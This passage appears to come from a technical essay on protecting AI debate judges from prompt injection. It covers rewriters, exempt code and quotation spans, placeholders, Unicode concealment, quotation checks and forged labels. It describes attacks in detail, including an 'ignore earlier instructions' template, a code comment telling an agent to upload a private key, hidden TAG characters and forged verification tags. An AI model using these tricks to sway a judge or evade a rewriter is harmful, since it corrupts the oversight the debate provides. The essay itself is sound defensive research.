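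Breaking up tokens stopped the most attacks but also did the most damage to honest judging. A rewriter may avoid that trade-off because it produces normal sentences. The one that Yang and colleagues tested did much less harm to honest scores, but they tested it only against a stylistic attack, so the two experiments don't show how well rewriting would protect a judge from prompt injection.

Re-tokenization may suit exempt spans because it can break up an optimised string without changing any characters in the quotation or code, provided the operator controls how the judge's input is divided into tokens. But it would also make the judge less accurate in reading the evidence itself. On these figures the loss outweighs the benefit, though Li, Xu and colleagues measured it on whole translations, not short passages.

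RobustJudge also suggests which attacks a rewriter most needs to stop. The strongest was the Combined Attack, a fixed template that joins several hand-written tricks, including a fake response and an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. On translations, it succeeded an average of 94.6% of the time across four judges when they gave scores, and 51.1% when they made comparisons. Strings optimised on one model generally transferred badly to the others. JudgeDeceiver did far better, but its attacker usually had the judge's weights. A debater without those weights may have more use for readable instructions, which are harder for a paraphrase to destroy.

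The rate at which judges failed to prefer the reference also varied by task. Averaged over three attacks and the same four judges, it was 74.0% for summaries of code, 61.7% for generated code, and between 28.3% and 30.9% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. In the tests on generated code, the attacker's submission was itself a program, so these results are among the closest to an attack in an exempt code block. But the rates include comparisons that the judge would have got wrong without any attack, so they don't show that attacks work better in code than in prose.

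### A rewriter with exemptions

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a rewriter whose instructions closely resemble those of a debate pipeline. INFUSE is a benchmark for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation, and 56 hand-written attacks placed in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and program output. In one example, a comment in a program contains an instruction to upload the user's private key.

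GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Merely noticing or quoting the attack did not count. Across 19 models with no defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6%. This is probably too low, because GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks in a sample of 219 runs that people checked, although the sample included extra cases on which automated judges disagreed.

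For the comparison of defences, Nguyen and colleagues used 20 attacks, five models and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The average success rate with no defence was therefore much higher, at 58.2%:

| Defence | How it works | Mean attack success | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instructions | Puts the user's task in brackets and reminds the agent after every command to follow only that task | 14.3% | 43.9 points |
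| Delimiters | Puts markers around everything the agent reads, with a warning not to obey it | 25.7% | 32.5 points |
| Rewriting | Paraphrases text before the agent reads it | 41.9% | 16.3 points |
| Qwen Guard | Uses a separate model to block text that looks malicious | 43.8% | 14.4 points |
| Llama Guard | Uses a separate model to block text that looks malicious | 44.0% | 14.2 points |

The rewriter had to produce neutral, factual information, remove commands, directives and similar language, and add nothing. It had to preserve code blocks, file paths, structured data and numbers exactly. These exemptions closely match those in a debate pipeline, except that they do not include quotations.

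The rewriter's instructions conflict when an attack sits inside protected text. If a code comment contains a command, the rewriter must remove it as a command but preserve it as code. The prompt gives neither rule priority, so the rewriter has to choose. In the debate pipeline, the rewriter never sees the code, so the command always reaches the judge. INFUSE's rewriter could prevent this by deleting the comment, but it could also make the result worse by damaging the legitimate code around it.

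Rewriting increased attack success for two of the five models, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. If the reported mean drop of 16.3 points weights the models equally, success must have fallen by about 30 points on average for the other three. Rewriting may therefore work quite well with some models and not at all with others, and the mean represents few of them.

The increases may be related to how the attacks are disguised. Many of INFUSE's attacks are written to look like a normal part of the job, such as a security check that the agent must complete before it can continue. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5, which was not in the defence comparison, often treated injected instructions as real prerequisites and carried them out along with the user's task. Rewriting such an order as neutral information could make it look more like a real requirement, but this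 is only a possible explanation because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the text before and after rewriting.

Chance and uneven testing could also explain the increases, which were small (2.5 and 4.9 points). For four of the five models, including both that got worse, the runs with rewriting covered only seven of the ten tasks, and only one of those four had a baseline limited to the same seven. Some of the reported changes therefore reflect a different mix of tasks as well as the defence.

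Each model also did its own rewriting. Nguyen and colleagues chose this design to avoid mixing the effects of two models, but it means that a model easily fooled as an agent also had to remove the attack. A debate operator can choose a stronger rewriter, and a rewriter that shares no weaknesses with the judge would be harder to beat. The INFUSE result may therefore understate how well rewriting works. It may also overstate it, because the attacks were fixed, handwritten texts that nobody adapted to the rewriter or its exemptions.

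The experiment cannot show whether the exemptions explain why 41.9% of attacks still succeeded after rewriting, because it had no version in which the rewriter changed everything, including the code and numbers. An attack could have survived because it was in protected text, because the rewriter preserved its meaning in prose, or because the rewriter obeyed it. A full rewrite might also have broken the agent's tasks, which would make a lower success rate hard to interpret.

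Results from attacks on agents also may not apply to judges. An agent may read many files and issue dozens of commands, while a judge reads a few arguments and returns a verdict. Even changing the agent software made a large difference in INFUSE. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded in their main tests, using the same model and task in two commercial coding tools, only 102 of 456 succeeded again.

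Delimiters and extra instructions were the best of INFUSE's five defences, yet they did not reduce attack success on RobustJudge's translation task. The extra instructions may have worked better in INFUSE because they came after everything the agent read. The attacks also had different aims. An order to upload a private key is unrelated to fixing a bug, but a judge has to give some score, so an order to give a high one fits its task. The ranking of defences for agents, including the permission controls and specially trained models that Nguyen and colleagues also tested, may not hold for judges.

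### The attacker chooses the location

Averages can hide the effect of an exemption even when a test covers the right kind of system. Suppose that, after rewriting, attacks in prose succeed 5% of the time and attacks in exempt spans 30% of the time. These numbers are invented. If a share $s$ of the test attacks are in spans, the average success rate in per cent is:

$$5(1-s) + 30s$$

The average attack success rate is 17.5% when half the attacks are in exempt spans and 7.5% when a tenth are. The lower average makes the pipeline look quite safe, even though the pipeline is the same in both cases. A debater who knows where attacks work best will put all of them in exempt spans and succeed 30% of the time.

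The same reasoning limits what the rewriter can achieve. Suppose that before the operator added the rewriter, attacks succeeded 40% of the time in prose and 30% of the time in spans, and that the rewriter cut the prose rate to 5%. The debater can switch to spans, so its best success rate falls only from 40% to 30%. Cutting the prose rate further, to 1%, would not lower that best rate, but halving the rate in spans would lower it to 15%.

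Even 30% may be too low if the debater can use both places in one turn. If the two attacks worked independently, at least one would succeed 33.5% of the time. They probably wouldn't be independent, because a judge that resists one order will often resist another, and two attacks would also give the opponent more to point out. Still, a capable attacker can achieve at least the success rate of the best single location. The 17.5% average applies only to an attacker who picks between the locations at random with equal probability.

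INFUSE's 41.9% is an average of this kind. It covers a fixed set of attacks in places that Nguyen and colleagues chose, so an attacker free to choose the best attack and place could do better. The Gemini figures are closer to what such an attacker would achieve, because they give the success rate of the best attack each method found.

Training could also lead a debater to favour spans, even without information about the exemption. In the invented example, a debater that attacked equally often in spans and in prose would earn rewards six times as often for the attacks in spans.

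## Extracting exempt spans and putting them back

A debater that benefits from keeping its exact text has a reason to get as much of its turn as possible exempted from rewriting. The operator therefore needs strict rules for what counts as an exempt span and a way to put each span back in place unchanged.

### The procedure

Extraction, rewriting and reinsertion break down into seven steps:

1. A parser, which is a program that divides text by fixed rules, looks for the markers of possible spans. These are quotation marks, the dollar signs around a formula, and code fences (lines of three or more backticks above and below a program).
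2. The parser accepts only the types on a short list. Anything else, such as a table or a block of HTML, goes to the rewriter as prose.
3. The program stores each accepted span with its type, its origin and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes.
4. It puts a placeholder where each span was.
5. The rewriter restates the prose around the placeholders.
6. The program checks that every placeholder appears exactly once, and that the rewriter has added no quotations, code or formulas of its own.
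7. It reinserts the stored spans and compares their hashes with the stored ones.

In the cooling example, the store would hold these records after the third step, along with the hashes:

| Placeholder | Type | Origin | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| `QUOTE-K7Q2` | Quotation | The instrument's manual, according to the debater | 66 characters |
| `CODE-M4XD` | Python code | The laboratory, according to the debater | 177 characters |
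| `FORMULA-T9RB` | Formula | The debater | 29 characters |

The origin is only the debater's claim until the pipeline checks it against the source. Numbers in the prose can stay visible to the rewriter, because a few digits leave little room for an attack and replacing each one with a placeholder would make the sentences hard to follow. Instead, the program can compare the numbers before and after rewriting, as PARSE does.

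The check in step 6 has to be automatic, because a sentence can read well without its placeholder. *From Tool Use to Technological Agency* (2026), on teaching translation software, gives an invented example with the English source "Delete {count} files?". The Catalan version fluently asks whether to delete the selected files but omits the count, an error that a simple program caught.

Models usually return placeholders intact. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested a tool that replaces personal data with placeholders before a language model reads a document. Two models of 9 and 12 billion parameters wrote summaries and reply letters, and the tool put the original values back. Across 760 answers in English, it restored at least 99% of the placeholders. An earlier version had failed whenever a model dropped one of a placeholder's brackets.

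That figure covers only the placeholders that appeared in the answers, because a summary may leave some out. A debate rewriter, however, must return every one. Beskorovainyi's check also accepts a value anywhere in the restored text, so it would not detect that two values were swapped.

Counting placeholders has the same weakness. Suppose the debater quotes both the manual and the laboratory's notes, and the rewriter swaps the two placeholders. Each still appears once, so the count is correct, but the judge reads the manual's rule as the laboratory's admission. Requiring the placeholders to stay in order would catch this swap. The program could also print the stored source beside each quotation, where the rewriter cannot change it.

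The operator also has to decide what to do when a check fails. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the table of hidden text outside the model and restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the table and passes further checks. Altered, invented or missing placeholders stay unresolved. In a debate, an unresolved placeholder could remove an honest debater's main evidence, so the pipeline should discard the rewrite and try again. If every attempt fails, it could ask the debater to resubmit. The pipeline should never use the original prose instead, because a debater could then avoid rewriting by making the rewriter fail.

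### Why a program should choose the spans

An operator could skip extraction and tell the rewriter to copy the exempt text exactly, as Nguyen and colleagues did for code and numbers in INFUSE. But language models often make copying errors. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with four to eight billion parameters to reproduce passages from long documents. On average, 51.9% of the outputs were exact, ranging from 76.9% for Python code to 13.7% for contract clauses. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 56.0% of the contract clauses exactly. Models changed characters in the middle of a passage, continued past its end or stopped too soon.

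A rewriter has an easier job than the models in the contract test, which also had to find the right clauses and put them in a structured format. Fine-tuning the three small models raised their average to 91.3%, but at that rate a rewriter would still get almost 9% of spans wrong. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also failed to copy many strings well within their input limits. One test used deliberately repetitive strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, so a 66-character quotation should be much easier to copy.

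Code can repair a model's copying errors afterwards. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), on software testing, describes a system in which a model writes out a whole program again with parts of it marked up. Separate code then restores everything between the marked parts from the original. A debate pipeline could similarly overwrite the rewriter's copies of exempt spans with the original text.

This repair would not protect the rewriter, which must read the spans to copy them. An instruction in a code comment could therefore influence the rewriter before the judge reads it. The debater could also claim that text is exempt, for example by writing that the next two paragraphs are a quotation and must stay unchanged. A parser with fixed rules would ignore that claim, but a language model might accept it.

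Fixed rules can also be wrong. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant whose developers automatically replaced usernames with placeholders. Two common Romanian words got into the list of usernames, and the program replaced them throughout the collection for eleven days. This altered about 3,000 passages before one of them revealed the error. An operator can look for such mistakes by running the parser on a varied set of honest arguments. This is harder with a rewriter that chooses the spans, because its choices may change with the surrounding wording.

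Placeholders keep attacks in exempt spans away from the rewriter, but it still reads the surrounding prose. An instruction in that prose might tell it to invent a quotation from the manual. *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage* (2026) divides the work similarly for programming tasks. A small model condenses the request, while the system copies the tests word for word. The model's instructions forbid it to produce code or section labels. In a debate, a program should enforce such a rule, because an attack could make the rewriter ignore it.

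### What the rewriter loses

A rewriter that sees only `CODE-M4XD` in place of a program can't use the program to interpret the surrounding text. For example, a debater might write, "It takes the first one, however early it came." The program makes it clear that "one" means a reading, but without it the rewriter may interpret "one" as a line or a quotation.

Placeholders inside a sentence can also cause grammatical errors. If the stored quotation is "must discard every reading" and the rewriter writes "The manual requires operators to `QUOTE-K7Q2`", the judge will read "requires operators to must discard every reading". Beskorovainyi met a related problem in Russian, where a name's ending depends on its role in the sentence. The tool correctly restored only 94.6% of the name placeholders, mainly because it produced wrong forms of surnames. A debate pipeline can't alter a quotation, so the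 surrounding sentence has to fit its exact words. The simplest solution is to put every quotation on its own line.

Machine-translation systems had a similar problem about a decade ago. According to *Modeling Target-side Inflection in Placeholder Translation* (2021), early systems replaced rare words with a single generic placeholder, which lost information about the words. Later systems used different placeholders for different kinds of word. The type names in the cooling example serve the same purpose.

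The operator could give the rewriter more context without showing it the span. *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage* supplies its model with function names that a fixed rule extracts from the tests. In a debate, however, the debater may have written those names, so a name phrased as an order would reach the rewriter. A description that the program generates from fixed terms, such as "Python function, six lines, two inputs", would be safer.

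Gu and colleagues estimate how much one passage depends on another by hiding the second and measuring how much harder it becomes for a small model to predict the first. An operator could use this measure on sample arguments to find prose that makes little sense without the spans extracted from it. Gu and colleagues' system uses the measure to keep important context visible, but a debate pipeline can't do that safely when the context might contain an attack.

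### When the boundaries go wrong

A debater can mislabel prose as code. If it puts its complaint about the "embarrassment" between code fences, a parser that checks only for fences will exempt the whole paragraph from rewriting. Checking that the text is valid Python would catch this, but the debater could pass the check by turning each sentence into a comment.

A debater could also leave out the closing fence. Markdown treats an unclosed fence as the start of a code block that runs to the end of the text, so omitting the fence after the cooling program would exempt everything that followed, including any new prose. The parser should reject such a turn and ask for a corrected version. An honest debater who made this mistake would only have to resubmit.

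Nested fences cause a different error. Markdown allows a fence of four backticks to enclose a line of three. A parser that looks only for the next three backticks would end the block at the inner line and send the rest of the code to the rewriter. It might also mistake the real closing fence for the start of a new block and exempt the prose below it.

A debater can forge a placeholder if its name is predictable. If the program called the manual's sentence `QUOTE-1`, the debater could write "The laboratory admits: `QUOTE-1`" in its prose, and the program would insert the manual's sentence there. Counting placeholders might catch the extra copy, but the count would still be correct if the rewriter dropped the genuine placeholder and kept the forged one. A forged placeholder in a code comment would never reach the rewriter, because the program removes code before rewriting. If the program reinserted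 the code before the quotation, it might then replace the forged placeholder in the comment too.

To prevent this, the program should choose random identifiers after the turn arrives and make sure that none already occurs in the debater's text. It should also reinsert all the spans in one pass, without searching the inserted text for more placeholders.

Even if the parser finds the right boundaries, the judge may infer different ones. Suppose the cooling program contained a text string with a line of three backticks. The parser could correctly treat that line as part of the program, while the judge might take it for the end of the code and read the rest of the string as a message from the operator.

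*enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a security framework for AI assistants, inserts an invisible character before the backticks in such lines. This changes the code, so the span is no longer an exact copy. A pipeline could instead discard the debater's fences and surround the code with its own, longer than any run of backticks inside. That leaves the code intact, but the judge could still mistake the boundary because a language model doesn't follow Markdown's rules as strictly as a parser does.

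### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard system for encoding text, includes characters that most programs don't display. Zero-width characters take up no space, and direction controls can change the order in which other characters appear on screen. The TAG block contains 128 characters, originally meant to label a text's language, that can be used to spell out a hidden message.

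Look-alikes are visible but easy to confuse, as with the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o", which usually look identical. If the debater put the Cyrillic letter into `room` on the fourth line of the cooling program, the code would look correct but fail because the altered name had no value.

In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (July 2026) studied eight techniques that malicious tools can use to attack coding agents. All eight delivered the attacker's text to the point where it would enter the model's input, and four escaped a keyword filter. Only the technique that used TAG characters both escaped the filter and was invisible on the screen where a person approves the tool. The filter first applied NFKC, a standard conversion that replaces many variant characters with ordinary ones, so NFKC alone did not expose the hidden text.

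Rashidi simulated the human reviewer with a program and did not test whether a language model would obey the hidden instructions. The result is therefore evidence about whether the instructions can be delivered, and gives no attack success rate for a judge. He recommends that software make such characters visible, normalise them or reject them.

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested language models in systems that answer questions from web pages. Attacks using zero-width characters succeeded 23.2% of the time with no defence. Unicode normalisation, which included removing these characters, reduced the rate to 7.8%. Among the attacks that succeeded despite the defences, 31% used invisible or look-alike characters in code. Guo and Wei warn that normalisation can miss look-alikes that a code fence preserves. This closely resembles the problem with exempt code, although none of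 their systems acted as a judge.

An operator therefore has to decide whether "exact" refers to a span's bytes or its visible content. Bytes are the numbers in which a computer stores the text. Preserving all of them also preserves anything hidden among them. Preserving only the visible content allows canonicalisation, which reduces the text to one standard form, but some of the changes can damage honest evidence:

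| Change | What it helps remove | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Delete TAG characters | Hidden messages | The flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Delete zero-width characters | Hidden separators within words | Persian spelling and some emoji |
| Delete direction controls | Code displayed in a misleading order | Quotations that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English |
| Apply NFKC | Variant forms of letters and digits | Powers: 10² becomes 102 |
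| Replace Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters | Deceptive variable names | Russian quotations |

Metere's cleaning function deletes direction controls and zero-width characters, including those that Persian needs, but the published list of deletions does not include the TAG block. Metere reports 356 software tests of the whole framework but does not report measuring whether the cleaning reduces attacks on a model.

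Stronger canonicalisation is useful for comparing texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) applies NFKC, standardises dashes and quotation marks, and lowercases everything before comparing model output with published books. These changes stop typographic differences from hiding a match, but they would be dangerous in the judge's copy. In the cooling example, lowercasing would make $T_0$, a temperature, look the same as `t0`, a time.

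For code, the pipeline could replace each invisible character with a visible code such as `U+200B` in the judge's copy. Deleting the character would be wrong if the dispute were about a bug it caused. For quotations, NFC is a safer conversion than NFKC, because it combines different encodings of the same character and leaves the raised 2 in 10² unchanged. The parser could then allow zero-width characters only in languages that need them. The store should keep the original and the judge's copy, with a hash for each, so an auditor can see what the cleaning changed.

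### Limits on size

The operator can limit the length of each span, the number of spans or their share of the turn. A limit of 200 characters per span would leave the cooling example intact and exclude the longest published attacks, but it would still allow the 58-character order and the 87-character optimised string. A limit low enough to exclude the order would also exclude the manual's 66-character sentence.

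Limiting the number of exempt spans makes it harder to split an attack across them. The cooling turn needs three, but an honest debater comparing two versions of a program with two passages from the manual needs at least four. If the limit is too low, the debater has to leave out evidence or describe it in prose that the rewriter may distort.

A limit on the share of exempt text would penalize technical arguments even more. The cooling turn has 174 characters of prose and 272 of exempt text, so 61% of it is exempt. A debater could meet a 50% limit by adding 98 characters of padding, so the share should be measured after rewriting, which may remove much of the padding. But the example rewrite cuts the prose to 87 characters, which raises the exempt share to 76%. An honest debater with nothing more to say would then need about three times as much prose to meet the limit.

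| Limit | What it makes harder | Main cost to an honest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each span | Long orders and long optimised strings | Cuts code or removes the context of a quotation |
| Number of spans | Attacks divided between several spans | Prevents comparisons between several pieces of evidence |
| Share of the turn | Turns made up mostly of exact text | Penalises short arguments about long evidence |

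A total allowance for the whole debate is more flexible. A debater could use it on one long program or several short quotations, but could not get more by spreading an attack over many turns. Equal allowances can still favour one side, since proving that a program has a bug may take more code than denying it. The operator could supply a shared copy of any program or document that both debaters need, so that it doesn't count against either allowance.

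## Checking quotations against their source

Unlike formulas or code that the debater writes, a quotation has a source that a program can check it against. The operator can therefore limit the exemption from rewriting to quotations whose words occur in the source. Debate researchers built such a check to stop debaters from inventing evidence, not to stop prompt injection, and on its own it leaves several attacks open.

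### The check in debate experiments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge could not, so quotations were its only direct view of the text. The check worked as follows:

1. The debater puts tags around any words it claims to have copied from the story.
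2. A program converts the quotation and the story to lower case and strips the punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for the quotation.
4. If it finds an exact match, it replaces the debater's tags with tags that mark the quotation as verified. Otherwise it uses tags that mark the quotation as unverified.
5. The judge reads both kinds, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations. Words in ordinary quotation marks count as unverified.

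Khan and colleagues tested whether the labels affected the judge by altering finished debates on 150 questions. They removed the tags or changed one side's verified labels to unverified, and left the quoted words unchanged. With an early prompt, the judge was about equally accurate whichever side lost its labels, so it believed unverified quotations as much as verified ones. They then explained the system more explicitly and told the judge to consider, while reasoning, whether verified quotations supported each debater. With this prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong debater's quotations were marked unverified and low when the correct debater's were. Khan and colleagues report that judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to.

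The stricter judge gave the correct debater's evidence less weight after the label changed, even though the evidence was just as true. Relying on the label is useful only as long as the debater cannot write it.

Judges in these debates were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could argue and quote, and least accurate when they could only argue. An operator who removed the prose because of this result would leave the judge reading only quotations, which are exempt from rewriting. The experiment measured honest and dishonest use of a story, not prompt injection.

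In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of check on three reading tasks. They renamed quotations "passages" because models asked for quotations tended to pick out lines of dialogue and found nothing in articles without characters. One published debate is about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater arguing that they are the same joined two parts of the article with an ellipsis, and the program marked the quotation unverified because the joined words never occur together. The quotation was a fair summary of the article, but the debater wrongly inferred from it that a duct which helps to form another is the same duct. Its opponent quoted the full passage to support the opposite answer.

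Exact matching also appears in ColMAD, a form of debate in which the debaters help each other find the truth, described by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* When tested on finding mistakes in other models' answers, ColMAD scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate on a 100-point measure that gives extra weight to catching every mistake. ColMAD also gave debaters a different goal and had them audit their own claims, so this lead doesn't measure the value of checking quotations. Chen and colleagues found a lot of "fake evidence" in the competitive debates, but they use the term for debaters who misinterpret the task's requirements, and exact matching would not catch that if the quoted words were real.

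### What a match proves

A match proves that the words occur in the source in that order, though the proof is slightly weaker if the program ignores punctuation. Suppose the instrument's manual gave a delay of "1.5 seconds". A program that strips every full stop would also accept "15 seconds", and the judge would see the debater's version labelled as verified. The pipeline can avoid this by using the match only to find the passage and then showing the judge the exact text from the source.

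A match doesn't prove that the debater selected the words fairly. In the cooling example, a debater could cut the manual's rule down to "Operators must discard every reading", which matches exactly and makes the instrument sound useless. Khan and colleagues' software could produce such fragments by accident, because when it had to cut an argument off in the middle of a quotation, it added a closing tag and sent the partial quotation to be checked.

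A quotation that matches its source can still be irrelevant. The opposing debater is supposed to point out misleading quotations, but it may miss the passage that would correct them. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates chose the wrong answer 12% of the time. In 67% of those cases, one cause was that the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

Finally, a match is no evidence that the words are safe for a model to read. Four quotations from the cooling debate show why the program cannot treat every match alike:

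| Quotation | In the manual? | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|---|
| An invented rule that allows early readings | No | Refuse the exemption |
| A sentence in the manual that orders any model reading it to side with the laboratory | Yes | Keep the exact words from the judge |
| The rule that operators must discard early readings | Yes | Show the exact words |
| A sentence from the opponent's last turn | No | Check it against the debate so far |

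Khan and colleagues' system still shows the judge a quotation that fails the check, with a warning label. That is reasonable for a false statement, which the judge can discount, but it is a poor defence against an instruction, because the judge has to read the instruction to see what the label applies to. In a pipeline with a rewriter, a quotation that fails should lose its exemption from rewriting. The program could return it to the debater for correction or send it to the rewriter as prose. Returning it is fairer to a debater whose quotation failed only because it contained an ellipsis.

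The order planted in the manual and the rule about early readings are both commands, and both pass string matching. String matching can't detect that the rule tells operators how to use an instrument while the order tells the judge how to decide. A filter that looks for sentences addressed to a model might, but it would fail in a debate about whether a web page contains a prompt injection, where the order is itself the evidence. Such a case needs one of the methods for marking or isolating untrusted text.

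The "verified" label may make a planted instruction more effective. The judge has been told to trust verified quotations, so the operator appears to endorse the instruction. A narrower label, such as "these words occur on page 12 of the manual", would at least be limited to what the program has checked.

A program that searches only the manual would mark an accurate quotation of the opponent as unverified, so the pipeline also needs to search the transcript, in the rewritten version that the judge has read. Otherwise a debater could put an order in the prose of its first turn, let the rewriter remove it, and quote its own original words in the second turn. The quotation would match the original transcript, and the order would reach the judge unchanged.

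The rewritten transcript still contains code and earlier quotations exactly as the debaters submitted them, so a debater who quotes an injected instruction from its opponent's code comment would repeat the attack. It would be safer to give the comment's location, for instance "the comment on line three", and describe what the instruction is meant to do.

### Forged labels

The labels in Khan and colleagues' debates are text tags. Debaters know the format because their prompt explains it and the transcript of earlier rounds contains examples. As described in the paper, the check leaves text outside the ordinary quotation tags unchanged. The description includes no step that removes verified tags typed by a debater, though the software may have had one. Without such a step, a debater could type verified tags around an invented quotation and bypass the check.

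A small calculation shows what forgery does to the label. Suppose 80 of every 100 quotations are genuine, the program labels all of those as verified, and debaters forge the label on a share $f$ of the 20 invented ones. The share of labelled quotations that are genuine is:

$$\frac{80}{80 + 20f}$$

If debaters forge no labels, every labelled quotation is genuine. If they put forged labels on half of their invented quotations, the share of labelled quotations that are genuine falls to 89%. If they label all of them, the share is 80%, the same as for quotations in general, so the label gives the judge no information. A judge that had learned to follow labels would then do worse than one that ignored them, because it would put extra trust in invented quotations.

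The program must therefore remove submitted tags before it adds its own. Deleting them once is not enough, because a debater can put a complete tag inside a split one, and deleting the complete tag joins the two halves into a new tag. The program should repeat the deletion until no tag remains, or replace the brackets that make the text a tag. It should first remove invisible characters, which could otherwise hide a tag from the search.

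Deletion is unsuitable for exempt code, because a program may legitimately contain the same characters. The operator could instead choose a random name for the label after the last turn arrives, as with placeholders. Debaters could not copy the name, provided that the transcript they read between rounds uses a different one. A random name also protects against a forged label in the source. If someone had planted the usual closing tag in the manual, followed by a fake message from the operator, a quotation of that passage would pass the check because it matches the manual exactly.

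The program should add the real labels when it reinserts the quotations, after the rewriter has finished. If the labels were already in the text, the rewriter could move them or invent new ones.

A debater can also forge a label in plain words by writing that a fact-checker has confirmed the quotation. Deleting tags would not remove that sentence, and a neutral rewriter might preserve it as a factual claim. The operator can tell the rewriter to leave out claims about verification and tell the judge that only the program's labels count. Both instructions work only if a language model follows them, so they are less reliable than controlling the tags.

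### Quoting by position

Instead of typing the quotation, the debater can name the source and give the positions where the passage begins and ends. The program can then copy the words from a stored version. In the cooling example, if the 66-character rule begins at character 4,120 of the manual, the debater would name the manual and give 4,120 as the starting position, along with the position where the rule ends.

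Debaters can quote a source by typing the text or by giving its position. If a debater types a rule from the manual, the program finds a match at character 4,120 and the judge receives the sentence with a label. If the debater instead submits "manual, 4,120 to 4,186", the program copies the characters in between. The judge reads the same sentence either way, but in the second case none of its characters come from the debater, who therefore can't invent a quotation, alter its punctuation or insert look-alike letters. Quoting by position also avoids the copying errors that models often make.

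Language models read tokens, not characters, so a debater that gives a quotation's character position may miscount and start in the middle of a word. Positions also change when somebody edits the source, so the pipeline has to store one version and give it to both debaters. Citing numbered sentences would be easier for a model than counting characters, and it would also remove some attacks.

One of these attacks, tested by Maloyan and Namiot, is a ten-word command whose words might well all appear somewhere in a long manual. A debater could spell out the command by quoting the words one at a time, each from a different page, and every quotation would be genuine. Typed quotations have the same weakness unless the check requires a minimum length, and Khan and colleagues mention none.

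Whole sentences also leave the debater far less to choose from. Suppose the manual has 40,000 characters and 500 sentences. The number of continuous passages that a debater can select by character position is:

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 40{,}001}{2} \approx 800 \text{ million}$$

If a debater can select only runs of one, two or three whole sentences from the 500-sentence manual, there are $500 + 499 + 498 = 1{,}497$ possible passages. A debater searching the manual for any text that happens to sway the judge would then have far fewer passages to choose from. The operator could also check all 1,497 before the debate, which would be impractical for 800 million.

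The table shows which attacks on the cooling debate each method would stop, if the typed check ignores punctuation and has no minimum length:

| Attack | Typed and matched | Character positions | Sentence numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a rule | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Change the punctuation of a real rule | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| Cut the rule off after "reading" | Possible | Possible | Stopped |
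| Spell out an order from single words | Possible | Possible | Very difficult |
| Quote a real sentence misleadingly | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Quote an order planted in the manual | Possible | Possible | Possible |

These entries follow from how the methods work, not from experiments. "Possible" means that the text would reach the judge, not that the judge would obey it.

### When a debater can influence the source

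Quoting by position doesn't prevent injection if the debater can edit the source. The debater can add an instruction to the judge as a complete sentence and cite that sentence by number. The program will then copy the instruction word for word and label it as genuine, so the debater is no worse off than if it could type any text it liked.

A debater may be able to do this without access to the operator's files. The manufacturer's printed manual would be hard to alter, but the laboratory's notes might be on a wiki that anyone can edit. If the pipeline accepts any web page as a source, the debater could publish one. The most dangerous arrangement is to fetch a page when a debater cites it, because the debater could read its opponent's argument, then edit the page in response before citing it.

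Khan and colleagues avoided poisoned sources by using fixed stories that neither debater could change, and Kenton and colleagues supplied the articles for their debates. Both studies therefore tested invented and misleading evidence, and an operator can learn little from them about poisoned sources. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that a tool for verifying quotations would be realistic when people supervise much more capable models. Many disputes also lack an agreed text that would settle them.

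If such a text exists, the operator should choose and store it before assigning answers to the debaters. This stops a debater from tailoring the source to its side, but the text could still contain an order that somebody planted earlier. Whoever planted it probably wouldn't have known the question, so the order might be too general to favour either side. A debater could still quote it whenever it helped. If a debater introduces a new document during the debate, the pipeline should send it to the rewriter like the debater's own writing, unless the operator can obtain the same text independently.

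Some protections against misleading quotations make poisoned sources more dangerous. The program could show the judge the sentences before and after each quotation, which would reveal when a debater had left out an important condition. But the judge would then also read any order planted in those sentences. The program could instead show the surrounding text only to the opponent, which can quote the missing condition if it matters. The opponent is also a language model, so a planted order might influence it, but it doesn't decide the verdict.

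## Checking code and formulas

Code and formulas that a debater writes can't be checked against a source, but they follow a grammar, so a parser can separate a calculation from the words around it. The operator can also often run code to find out what it does. Both checks catch attacks that would get through if code and formulas were exempt from rewriting, but they can also remove things an honest debater needs.

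### Four kinds of text in a program

A program's statements tell the computer what to do. Most programs also contain comments, which the computer normally ignores, and string literals, which are fixed pieces of text between quotation marks. Identifiers are the names the programmer chose for variables and functions. The judge reads all of these as text, so words in any of them can influence its verdict.

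Suppose the laboratory's own copy of the cooling program has the comment "The logger drops the first minute" above the second line. If the comment is true, the first reading in the list is valid and the complaint fails. The comment could therefore decide the debate even though it has no effect on the calculation.

| Part of the program | Can the pipeline change it without changing what the program does? | When it may be the evidence in dispute |
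|---|---|---|
| Executable statement | Rarely | Almost always |
| Comment | Usually, by deleting it | The debate is about what the programmer knew or claimed |
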